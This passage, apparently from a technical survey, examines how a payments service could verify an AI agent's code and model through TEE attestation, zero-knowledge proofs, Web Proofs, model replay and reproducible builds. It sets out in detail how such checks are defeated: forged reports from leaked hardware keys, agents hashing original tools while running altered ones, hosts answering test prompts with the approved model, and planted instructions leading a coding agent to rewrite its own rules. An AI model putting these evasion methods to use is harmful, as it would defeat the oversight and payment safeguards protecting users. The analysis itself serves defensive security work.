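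Omega instead puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine, where a new agent starts in about a tenth of a second. Because the agents share a platform, Omega needs to measure it only once. Omega calls this method differential attestation because each new report adds only the missing measurements.

The first time someone uses an application, Omega fetches the agent's code, the model, any adapters and the provider's policy from a registry. (Adapters are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task.) It hashes each of them and keeps the digests in protected memory, so the report on each task needs new digests only of the user's input, the user's policy and the result, along with a nonce from the user. The paper gives average times over 100 runs:

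| What Omega attests | Time | When it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | Once, before the first request |
| Model | 15.6 s | When the model is new |
| Agent | 1.6 s | When the agent is new |
| Input and output | About 0.2 s | For every task |

Attestation would thus add almost 26 seconds to the invoice agent's first task and about 0.2 seconds to each later task. A second agent that used the same model would add a one-time 1.6 seconds. Hashing the model takes the longest because its weights are by far the largest file.

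The payments service would need to change the protocol slightly. Omega issues the complete report when a task ends, but the service has to decide about the token before the agent pays anything. By then Omega holds the digests of the agent, model, adapters and provider's policy, so it could report those early and the result later. The service would also have to send its own nonce, since the user's nonce shows freshness only to the user.

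The evaluation supports the claims about speed better than the claims about security. The prototype does not implement the three privilege levels, and the designers tested it without the measured start-up. They estimate from a separate test that the levels would slow an agent by at most 0.03%. That slowdown is negligible, but the tested prototype lacked the hardware barrier that is supposed to keep an altered agent away from the virtual TPM. A verifier also has to trust a lot of code, since the platform software uses Linux and the orchestrator is a Python program.

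The designers verified the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, then a genuine Omega instance computed the result and an attacker on the network learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the attestation reports from the processor and the GPU are sound.

Omega also does not defend against denial of service, so a hostile cloud operator could stop the invoice agent, but this would not give an altered agent a valid report. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing or patterns of memory access, are also excluded. Once Omega has validated a component, it assumes that the component behaves as measured and does not handle a later compromise. Research on runtime registers and control-flow attestation aims to close this gap. Finally, Omega excludes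 physical attacks, which has become a more serious limitation since researchers showed in 2025 how cheap these attacks are.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A TEE's encrypted data travels between the processor and the memory modules over a bus. The recent attacks all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and can monitor or interfere with the traffic.

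*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the deterministic encryption used in server TEEs. Identical data at the same address gives identical ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. An attacker who cannot decrypt a value can still recognise it when it recurs, and can work out a secret from enough recognisable values. Intel's earlier SGX technology for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server version gave up this protection to increase the encrypted memory it supports from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

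| Attack | Disclosed | Platforms | Cost of equipment | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Exposes SGX attestation keys, according to Intel |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Researchers extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Researchers extracted the Intel key that certifies attestation keys |
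| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $200 | Researchers forged reports on TDX |

The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they took their key from a machine that Intel's attestation service would have rated as fully trusted. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* notes that they built their device from second-hand electronics. Battering RAM is cheaper, and its interposer can redirect memory accesses as well as observe them. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says both attacks defeat attestation as well as confidentiality.

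TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, the newer type of memory, and to the confidential virtual machines that an agent platform would use. Earlier research had estimated that equipment for watching a memory bus would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated logic analysers. They also had to modify the server's operating system, which an operator can do. On Intel machines with current security updates, they extracted the key that certifies all other attestation keys on the processor. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine, but they do not report taking AMD's own attestation key. The AMD result is still a problem for the invoice agent, because an attacker could steal a key or token from an agent whose evidence was accurate.

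De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, instead exploit server TEEs' inability to check that encrypted data in memory is the latest version. Their interposer silently discards selected writes, so the processor keeps reading old data that still decrypts correctly. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, it runs at the memory's full speed, and it takes minutes to install. On Intel TDX, the researchers took control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* gives the cost as under $200 and describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

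### What a leaked key allows

An attestation report counts as evidence because only a genuine chip should be able to sign it. In its simplest form, with K as the chip's private key and M as the measurement, the invoice agent's report is

```
report = Sign(K, M || nonce)
```

A genuine chip sets M to what it measured, but someone who has extracted K can sign any value of M. Suppose such an attacker runs the invoice agent with the altered tools T* on a server without a TEE. Anyone with a copy of the approved scaffold can compute its measurement. When the payments service passes on the verifier's nonce, the attacker signs the approved measurement and the nonce with K and sends the result back.

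The verifier confirms that the chipmaker certified the key, that the nonce is the one it issued, and that the measurement equals the reference value, so the altered agent gets its token. Measuring more components would not help, because the attacker can copy the approved value for each one. The attacker could also defeat more frequent challenges by signing a new report each time.

Intel certifies a long-lived key in each of its processors, that key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the long-lived key and used it to certify their own attestation keys. They could then sign any report they liked, on any computer.

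With forged Intel reports, they could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and they ran GPU workloads without any TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. Omega's combined report would not prevent this if the processor's key had leaked. It ties the GPU to the processor by putting a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's report, so whoever can sign the processor's report can insert the hash of any GPU's report.

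A verifier can reject a leaked key once it learns of the leak. But KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues from Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace, so the verifier might not find out.

### Forged reports without physical access

Some attacks disclosed in 2026 require only control of the host's software, which a cloud operator has by definition. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one from ETH Zurich. Malicious firmware prevents the processor from setting up the Reverse Map Table, but SEV-SNP still reports that setup succeeded. The host can then read and write the memory of confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The researchers report that the attack works every time. Omega's privilege levels depend on the same table, so they would give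 no protection against it.

AMD accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability and released firmware updates. In September 2026, the same research project published a related attack, XCA's *Mior*, which also leaves memory protections uninitialised and lets a malicious host forge valid reports.

StackWarp lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The host could then change what the invoice agent does, even though the agent's report would be genuine and its measurement correct. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and issued processor updates for most of the affected products in July and October 2025.

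Updates can fix flaws like these, and a verifier can require them because an SEV-SNP report states the firmware version. AMD derives each chip's attestation key partly from that version, so that outdated firmware cannot sign as if it were current. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) defeats this safeguard on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, by extracting the key's secret seed with software alone. Someone with the seed can compute the key for any firmware version, including versions the machine has never run. A report from one of these processors therefore no longer proves that its firmware is up to date.

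### When the operator has physical access

Intel and AMD treat the memory-bus attacks differently from Fabricked. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says its memory encryption has never covered attackers with physical access, and that it will not register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It recommends an integrity mode, available on its newer server processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel maintains this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

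The companies' position is consistent, since they had published these limits before the attacks. But many people use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator, who has the easiest physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that anyone can join from any location by presenting a valid attestation. One of them, BuilderNet, handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a malicious operator there could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

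For the invoice agent, the danger depends on who owns the server. In a large cloud company's data centre, an outside attacker would have to get past the guards and find the right machine, so *TEE Anchor* rates such sites as more resistant. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as the remaining routes. A small firm that hosts invoice agents for hundreds of customers on its own servers, however, has the machines in its building and complete control of their software. If it is dishonest, it can profit directly from redirecting payments, and equipment costing $1,000 would hardly deter it. The company using the agent faces the same danger if it runs the agent in its own server room and one of its administrators wants to steal from it.

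If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate the invoice agent, even when the real agent runs in a guarded data centre. The verifier therefore has to know which machine signed the report and where that machine is. Intel advises relying parties to consider a platform's physical protection, and says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines present during attestation. Chuang and colleagues describe two measures that several TEE projects are now introducing. One verifies that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, and the stricter one accepts only listed processors.

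A list of processors would stop an attacker who used a key from a server bought elsewhere, but not one who extracted the key from a listed server, so the payments service would have to trust the people who guard the listed machines. Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

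## Evidence without trusted hardware

Many agents run on machines, such as developers' laptops, where no chip attests to the scaffold. A verifier can then rely only on what the machine's software reports about itself, or on records that the verifier can check independently. Self-reports are easy to produce but also easy to forge. Checkable records are much stronger evidence, but they take longer to produce and cover only part of what an agent does.

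### A program that reports its own hash

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a laptop, and its developer adds a function that hashes the control loop L, the tools T and the configuration file C whenever the agent asks for a token. The approved scaffold sends

```
d = H(L || T || C)
```

An attacker who replaces T with an altered version T* can also replace the reporting function. The new function can return d as a fixed value instead of computing a hash, and the attacker can learn d by running the approved scaffold once.

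A nonce r rules out a fixed answer, because the payments service now expects H(r || L || T || C), which differs for every request. But the attacker can keep a copy of the original tools in another folder. The altered agent then pays invoices with T* and hashes T whenever the service requests a digest. Both versions fail because the program being checked measures itself. They still catch changes by people who cannot alter the reporting function or have no reason to. If a vendor ships a new version of a tool, for example, the digest changes and the payments service detects the mismatch.

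*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* includes tests of such checks. Its monitor runs in the same process as the agent. Just before the agent calls its model, the monitor compares the model, a web-search tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values. The designers tried each attack up to 75 times across five models:

| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
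| Substituted model | 0% | 100% |
| Tampered tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, an attack failed only when the model refused to take part. Refusals did not stop model substitution, because the task given to the substituted model contained nothing to refuse.

These attackers changed the agent but not the monitor, so the 100% figures don't apply to an attacker who controls the machine. *ATI* acknowledges that its monitor cannot guarantee integrity in that case. The tool check covers only one web-search tool. It identifies the approved code by module and function name, so a function rewritten under the same name would presumably pass.

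The designers also released a software package, which they did not use in these tests. With the package, an organisation records the approved model, tools and prompt hash in its agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation checks the report against the token. The sender's machine generates the report, so a compromised machine can sign a false one. The signature still identifies the machine that made the report, which could help in a dispute.

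### Keys that the user's software can read

A secret key seems able to distinguish genuine reports from forged ones, but only if the attacker cannot read it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system that manages coding agents' instruction files, which developers often copy without recording their source. In a survey of 10,008 public GitHub repositories, about 10% of such files were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories.

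Madatha's system hashes each file when it installs it and stops if the digest is wrong. It then lists the installed files in a lockfile and stamps the lockfile with an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key k:

```
stamp = HMAC(k, lockfile)
```

Anyone who edits the lockfile needs k to produce the matching stamp, but by default k is stored on the same machine. Madatha says that any process running as the same user can read it and forge a valid stamp, so the stamp detects accidents such as a botched merge, not deliberate tampering.

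For a coding agent, that process could be the agent itself. It runs shell commands under the developer's account, so instructions planted in a repository could lead it to rewrite its own rules and stamp the lockfile again.

Madatha suggests using a signing key that belongs to the organisation, but has not built this. If the key stayed on a separate server, software on the laptop could not forge the stamp. The stamp would then show that the organisation had approved the lockfile, but not that the agent had loaded the files listed in it.

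### Claude Code's client check

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, contains a check that may rely on a similar secret. The scaffold runs on the user's machine and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. The check is meant to let the server confirm that a request comes from the official scaffold, which matters to Anthropic because of its dispute with makers of third-party scaffolds. The check became public on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included the program's readable source code in a release.

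*Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, a commentary on the exposed code, reproduces the relevant lines. Most of Claude Code is TypeScript, which runs as JavaScript. When a feature flag is on, the JavaScript part puts a placeholder in the request, and native code below the JavaScript layer replaces it with a computed value of the same length before the request leaves the machine. Anthropic's engineers explain in a comment beside these lines that the server verifies the value to confirm that the request came from a real Claude Code client.

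This comment is Anthropic's own statement of the purpose, but the exposed code omits much of the mechanism. The native code that computes the value is in a private repository, and Anthropic's servers check the value, so the lines do not show what the server does with a wrong one. They also do not show which releases included the check, because the feature flag is set when Anthropic builds the program. The comment also leaves unclear whether the value depends on the JavaScript code, which contains the scaffold's control loop and prompts. If it does not, someone could change the prompts and the value would still be correct.

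The commentary calls the mechanism "DRM attestation" and treats the server's validation as the last line of defence. This is a plausible reading of the engineers' comment, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it from the client's code.

The limits of such a check follow from where it runs. Suppose that the native code computes a value v from the request q and a secret s:

```
v = f(s, q)
```

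Every installed copy of the program must contain everything needed to compute v, including the secret s if there is one. The user owns the machine and can examine or change anything on it. A valid v therefore shows only that the sender had access to f and s. A TPM's private key, by contrast, never leaves the chip.

The check still makes imitation more difficult, because native code is harder to study than JavaScript and Anthropic can change the computation in a new release. The commentary similarly suggests that the real aim may be to make most imitators give up. That might be enough for a company that wants to discourage unofficial clients, but it would not be enough for the payments service, where the loss from a single successful forgery could outweigh the effort of producing it.

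### Proving that a committed program ran

A verifier can ask for a mathematical proof of the computation instead of depending on secrets on the user's machine. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof about the run. The proof lets the verifier check that a statement about the run is true without seeing the private information behind it.

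The agent's owner first publishes a commitment C_P to the program P, which works much like a hash, on a blockchain. For public inputs x_pub, private inputs x_prv and an output y, the proof then establishes that

```
P(x_pub, x_prv) = y   and   CommitProg(P) = C_P
```

To produce the proof, the virtual machine records every state the program passes through. It also turns the program's instructions into equations that each pair of consecutive states must satisfy. The proof shows that some sequence of states satisfies all the equations and leads from the inputs to y. The verifier can check this against C_P without rerunning the program.

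Suppose the payments service accepts a payment order only if it is the output y of such a proof. An altered invoice agent P* has a different commitment, so the service would reject a proof for P*. If the attacker claims the original commitment instead, the states of P* violate the equations for P wherever the two programs behave differently, and finding a false proof that passes is computationally infeasible. The attacker can still run the original program and obtain a valid proof, but only for the payment order that program produces. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the machine and hold the agent's private keys. If their cryptographic assumptions hold, the method satisfies the second premise for the committed program without trusted hardware.

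An agent also receives data from outside the virtual machine, most importantly the model's replies. Websites and model providers protect their connections with TLS. The design proves inside the virtual machine that each reply came over a valid TLS connection from the named server. Each new proof also verifies the previous one, so the attacker cannot omit or reorder steps.

Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the agent starts, the prototype proves that the operator's face matches a stored template and that the configuration matches a published hash. It then proves each turn, meaning one call to the model and the tool call that follows.

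| Step | Run the program | Produce the proof | Check the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The five steps took 73 milliseconds to run and more than two and a half minutes to prove. A forty-second wait might be acceptable before a large payment, but a coding agent that makes 100 tool calls would need over an hour of proving at this rate. In the measurements, the proof grew by about 250 kilobytes with each step, which contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that it stays between 150 and 250 kilobytes however long the session lasts.

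The proof also leaves out several things that affect payments. For example, Zhou objects to the scheme because the proofs stay valid when the agent acquires a new tool. The developer could close this gap by writing the loop to accept only tools listed in the committed configuration.

Lin and colleagues' protocol also doesn't prove the model's computation. The model is a remote service, and the proof shows only which server sent the reply, not which model the server ran. This contradicts Zhou's description of the method as proving a complete pass through the language model, at about 120 seconds per interaction.

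A proof also cannot show that data from the machine's own devices is genuine. The face check proves that two lists of numbers are similar enough, but not that a camera has just produced one of them. Someone who controls the machine could supply the stored template as if it came from a new photograph. Similarly, if `read_invoice` opens a local file, the invoice could be forged and the proof would still be valid.

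### Proving each exchange with an outside service

Proving the whole control loop takes a lot of computation, and for many agents most of the important decisions happen outside the loop, in the hosted model. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) therefore prove an agent's exchanges with its model and tools separately. The main adversary in their threat model is the host, meaning whoever operates the machine that runs the agent.

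The first step is to write an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and each of its tools and states how a verifier can check the output of each one. For the invoice agent, the model's entry might give the server's address, the rules for building requests and reading replies, and the public key of a party that witnesses the connection. The hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity.

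The verifier checks a proof for every step and confirms that the steps are consistent with each other. For example, if the model issued a tool call, the same call must appear in the next part of the record. Grigor and colleagues prove that an agent checked this way is secure if its components are. If a verifier accepts a false output with a consistent record, someone must have forged at least one component's proof, which that component's proof system makes infeasible.

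The guarantee covers only attackers whom every component's proof can withstand. With Adv standing for the set of attackers that a proof withstands, this means

```
Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ ... ∩ Adv(tool n)
```

The sign ∩ means the attackers that belong to all the sets. If the proof for the model relies on an honest witness and the proof for `read_invoice` relies on a TEE, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can corrupt the witness or extract the TEE's key. Adding a component can therefore weaken the evidence for the whole agent.

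#### Web Proofs

For hosted models, Grigor and colleagues use what they call Web Proofs. The host and a witness, called the notary, jointly set up a TLS connection to the model's server, and neither can complete it alone. Only the host sees the text. When the exchange ends, the notary signs a commitment to it, and the host can reveal selected parts to a verifier and hide others, such as a password. The model's provider doesn't have to change anything.

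Suppose an altered control loop changes the account number after the model has requested a payment. The payments service asks for the Web Proof of the model's reply, finds that the account numbers don't match, and refuses the payment. The service can detect this change without measuring the control loop.

However, it can't detect every change to the loop. If someone deletes the check against the payment limit, the model's request and the payment order still match. The payments service would have to apply the limit itself, or the identity document would have to list the check as a component with its own proof. To confirm that the host used the approved system prompt, the verifier also needs either to see the prompt in the request or to have a further proof about it, but the host may want to keep the prompt secret.

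The tests used short messages, with about 500 bytes in each request and one kilobyte in each reply:

| Model | Direct call | First call with a Web Proof | 32nd call with a Web Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

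By the 32nd call, the slowdown was more than threefold for four of the five models. Grigor and colleagues' description of it as typically less than threefold holds for the first call. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so the notary has more data to process every time. The scaffold could limit this growth by summarising older messages. The researchers' own notary handled at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and a real agent's prompt, with its tool descriptions and documents, can be much longer than the test messages.

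A TEE can also relay data between the agent and a service and sign what passes through. In the tests, a relayed call took at most about 20% longer than a direct one. But the relay handles the data in plain text, so an attacker who breaks the TEE can read passwords and prompts. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that uses the relay for public market prices and Web Proofs for calls to its model. Decisions took 5.8 seconds on average with Web Proofs, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay also handled the model calls.

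#### What the host can still do

Web Proofs remove the need to trust the host's hardware, but they require trust in the notary. Anyone with the notary's signing key can fabricate exchanges, so the company that runs the invoice agent should not also run its notary. Running the notary in a TEE offers some protection, but the evidence then depends partly on trusted hardware again. The TEE also made a 32-call session about 12% slower.

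The host also chooses which proofs to show. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a dishonest host could run the invoice agent twenty times, get a genuine proof each time, and submit only the answer it prefers. The host could also submit an old proof again, because the scheme does not yet establish when an exchange took place. The payments service could prevent simple reuse by requiring a nonce in the request to the model and accepting each nonce only once, but the host could still run the agent repeatedly with the same nonce.

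Finally, Grigor and colleagues assume that the model's provider is honest. A mathematical proof of the model's own computation would remove this assumption, but it remains impractical for large models. They cite about 15 seconds to prove an output of LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters. Current language models have roughly a million times as many parameters.

### Running the model again

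A verifier that can't get a proof of the model's computation can repeat the computation instead. Zhou proposes that the agent record its inputs, outputs, random seed and settings, so that a verifier can later run the declared model on the same input and compare the outputs. The sender must also sign each input, because a dishonest agent could otherwise invent one to fit its output.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhou compares answers using CharMatch, a character-by-character similarity score from 0 to 1. An answer passes if its score reaches a threshold θ. An agent can pass a few checks by luck, and Zhou derives a limit on how different its model can be after the agent has passed n checks.

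Let p be the proportion of all prompts on which the agent's actual model would fail the check. If the verifier picks n prompts independently and at random, the probability that the agent passes every check is

```
P(all n pass) = (1 − p)^n
```

Now choose a small probability α, such as 5%. If p is large, the chance of passing all n checks is less than α, and the verifier rules out that value of p. The values that remain are those for which

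```
(1 − p)^n ≥ α
    1 − p ≥ α^(1/n)
        p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)
```

The right-hand side of the last line is the bound ε. With α = 0.05 and n = 50,

```
ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 1 − 0.942 = 0.058
```

After 50 successful checks, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 5.8% of prompts. This figure is a limit on how often a substitute model could give a detectably different answer, not the probability that someone has substituted the model.

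A model that fails on 10% of prompts would pass all 50 checks about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who wants to redirect payments to one supplier might change the answer for only one prompt in a thousand. The altered agent would pass all 50 checks about 95% of the time. Even a model that stays within the bound could mishandle 58 of every 1,000 invoices. The verifier needs about 300 checks to lower the bound to 1% at the same level of confidence.

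The calculation also assumes that the tested prompts are typical of the agent's work and that the agent can't recognise them. If the verifier sends special test prompts, a dishonest host could use the approved model for those and another model for the rest. It is safer to select prompts from the signed record after the agent has answered them.

#### How repeatable models are

Zhou compared repeated answers from nine models offered by seven providers. The average similarity ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Claude Sonnet scored 0.823 and DeepSeek 0.225. If a genuine model's repeated answers have little in common, a low score is weak evidence that someone has replaced it.

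The threshold has to allow for this variation. Zhou sets it at 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose. The average similarity reported for models from different providers is 0.114, which is above the prose threshold, although Zhou argues that such models fall well below it. A substitute model could therefore often pass a check on prose that used this score alone, so Zhou adds three other measures of similarity and flags an answer if any of the four is too low.

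A high threshold can miss important differences too. If a payment request has 200 characters and someone changes two digits of the account number, 99% of the characters still match. The payments service should compare the account number and the amount exactly, and use similarity scores only for the surrounding text.

The verifier also needs reliable access to the declared model. If it repeats the request through the same provider, and the provider always serves a cheaper model under the approved name, the answers will match. An independent copy of the weights would solve this, but providers of closed models don't usually supply one.

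When several agents work in sequence, one that can't be replayed weakens the evidence for everything after it. Suppose another agent extracts the details from each invoice and passes them to the invoice agent. If nobody can replay the extracting agent, replaying the invoice agent shows only that it processed those details faithfully, not that they were correct. Zhou proves this for chains of any length and recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable at the end.

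The control loop is easier to repeat than the model because it is ordinary software. If the record contains the model's replies, the tool outputs and anything else the loop reads, such as the time, the verifier can run the approved loop on them and expect its output to match the record exactly. This check would reveal that the payment limit was missing whenever the agent had paid more than the limit allows. The check and Web Proofs of the model's replies would together cover much of the invoice agent without trusted hardware.

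All of this evidence, including replays and proofs of outputs, is available only after the agent has done the work, whereas a TPM report can support a token before the agent starts. The payments service would have to hold each payment until it had checked the evidence, or issue the token first and revoke it if a later check failed.

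## What the measurement is compared with

A matching measurement shows only that the invoice agent's machine runs software with a certain digest. The third premise also requires that somebody reviewed the source code and that the digest belongs to the program built from it. Usually the developer supplies both the program and its reference value. Imamura points out in *Attestable Audit* (2026) that if the program is private, the verifier can confirm that the digest matches but has to rely on the developer's account of what the program does.

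Even an honest developer may be wrong about the program, because attackers can change it during the build. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and added their own code to its updates. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the source repository showed no changes, so only a forensic examination of the build machines revealed the attack.

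### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same output, bit for bit. A reviewer can then read the invoice agent's source, build the agent on another machine and compare the resulting measurement with the reference value. If the two match, the reviewer knows that the reference value corresponds to that source, without trusting the developer's build server. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) adds that not every user has to make this comparison, since a few skilled people can publish the values they have checked.

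Most builds are not reproducible by default. Suppose the developer ships the invoice agent as a container image, an archive that holds the agent together with the system files it needs. A recipe called a Dockerfile starts from a Linux base image, installs Python and some libraries, and copies in the control loop, the tools and the prompt. The developer builds the image on Monday and a reviewer builds it again on Thursday from the same recipe. The two images can differ for several reasons:

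| Cause | What differs between the two builds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The archive records when each file last changed, and some programs contain their own build date | Set every date to a fixed value |
| File paths | The developer builds in `/home/dev/agent` and the reviewer in `/tmp/review`, and compiled libraries contain the path | Always build in the same directory, or have the compiler remove the path |
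| File ordering | Two file systems list the same directory in different orders, and the archive follows the listing | Sort the files first |
| Unpinned dependencies | The Dockerfile requests a library without giving a version, and a new version comes out on Wednesday | Specify the version and hash of every dependency |

Dates, paths and file order rarely affect what the agent does, but a change in any of them changes the digest. A new library version changes the digest too, and may also change the agent's behaviour. One developer told Wilde and colleagues that Docker does not pin its inputs, so an `apt install` command in the recipe fetches whatever version is current.

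Some builds also include random values. Nginx-SGX and MongoDB-SGX, which run a web server and a database inside Intel's SGX, generate a new certificate during every build, so each build has a different measurement.

A program is reproducible only if all its dependencies are. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that nobody could reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. Companies that run TEEs have started similar work. In *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, a conference proposal from Meta, Lilly (2026) argues that a TEE's measurement is meaningful only if an outsider can rebuild the kernel and obtain the expected value.

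Matching builds can still be malicious. Ken Thompson explained in his Turing Award lecture how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles. If the developer and the reviewer both use such a compiler, both images will contain the backdoor and their digests will match.

### A study of 115 deployments

Wilde and colleagues tested how often an outsider can link a TEE deployment to its source. They started with 232 applications from a public list of SGX projects on GitHub and 35 products from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept only software that runs in a TEE or contributes code to one. They dropped marketplace products that customers can buy only by contacting the vendor, projects with no code changes after January 2020, and projects that their developers had archived or marked as unsuitable for production. This left 115 deployments.

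Of these, 27 offered both source code and a reference measurement, either stated as a value or calculable from a released program. Another 59 offered only source code, 7 only a reference measurement, and 22 neither. The researchers compiled 25 of the 27 without help. The other two needed dependencies that were no longer available.

Ten deployments produced the expected measurement. Public documentation was enough for seven, and the developers had to supply missing details for the other three. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, for example, matched on SGX only after its developers disclosed the directory they had built it in. Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, did not match on the version of Ubuntu named in its documentation, so the researchers had to recreate the developers' Debian environment.

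For 11 of the 17 that failed, the developers never replied and the cause is unknown. The researchers examined one of these, the payment network MobileCoin, by varying the build time, the path and the file system. The measurement was the same each time but never matched the published one. Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, could not match on SGX by design, because its production build includes a signature made with an undisclosed key. Nobody outside the project can therefore confirm that the SGX version in use comes from the public source. The project's newer version for AMD SEV-SNP did match.

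The study shows only that an outsider cannot check whether the other 105 deployments run their source, not that they run something different. The sample includes 31 academic prototypes, none of which were reproducible. Without them, 10 of the remaining 84 deployments were reproducible. Most of the sample uses SGX, whereas an agent scaffold is more likely to run in a confidential virtual machine. Among the non-academic deployments, 4 of 14 on SEV-SNP and none of 3 on Intel TDX were reproducible, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference between the technologies.

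The choice of build tool had a clearer effect. Three of the seven projects that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto were reproducible, compared with 3 of the 57 that specified no main build system. These tools require developers to pin the exact version of each input, which solves the invoice agent's problem with unpinned libraries.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software. Only one called reproducibility a priority, and eight gave it little or no priority (ten, according to the paper's introduction). Seven took reproducibility to mean that other people could repeat published results or outputs, while three described building an identical binary from the source. Half of the developers complained of limited control over the build environment, for example because its dependencies came from outside the team.

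One developer's organisation had an employee work full-time for five or six weeks to make its builds reproducible. That seems affordable for software that handles payments. But the developer who treated reproducibility as a priority said that customers often lose interest when they learn what verification involves, and are satisfied with a checkbox. The interviews are only a rough guide to the industry, because most of the people the researchers invited did not respond and half of the participants held academic positions.

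### Alternatives to rebuilding

If nobody outside the developer's company can rebuild the invoice agent, the payments service needs another reason to accept the reference value. Each of the available methods depends on trusting someone or something else:

| Method | What it establishes | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Which source the program comes from | The compiler, and whoever rebuilt the program |
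| Developer's signature | Who approved the program | The developer, and the secrecy of the signing key |
| Build inside a TEE | Which source the program comes from | The TEE, the software on the build machine and the compiler |
| Public log of releases | That the program is on a public record | That someone inspects the releases and that everyone sees the same log |
| Audit inside a TEE | What an automated audit found in the source | The TEE and the audit tools |

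#### The developer's signature

An SGX report contains the measurement of the code and a signer identity derived from the developer's public key. A verifier can check the signer identity alone and accept anything the developer has signed. This makes updates easy because a new release needs no new reference value.

However, the developer, or anyone who stole the key, could sign a version of the invoice agent that redirects payments. The signer identity would be correct in both cases. A company might accept this risk for an agent written by its own staff, but a payments service that deals with hundreds of unfamiliar developers would have to trust all of them. If an independent reviewer signed the approved digests instead, the payments service would have to trust only the reviewer. One developer in the interviews suggested something similar, a trusted authority that issues certificates for signing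 enclave code.

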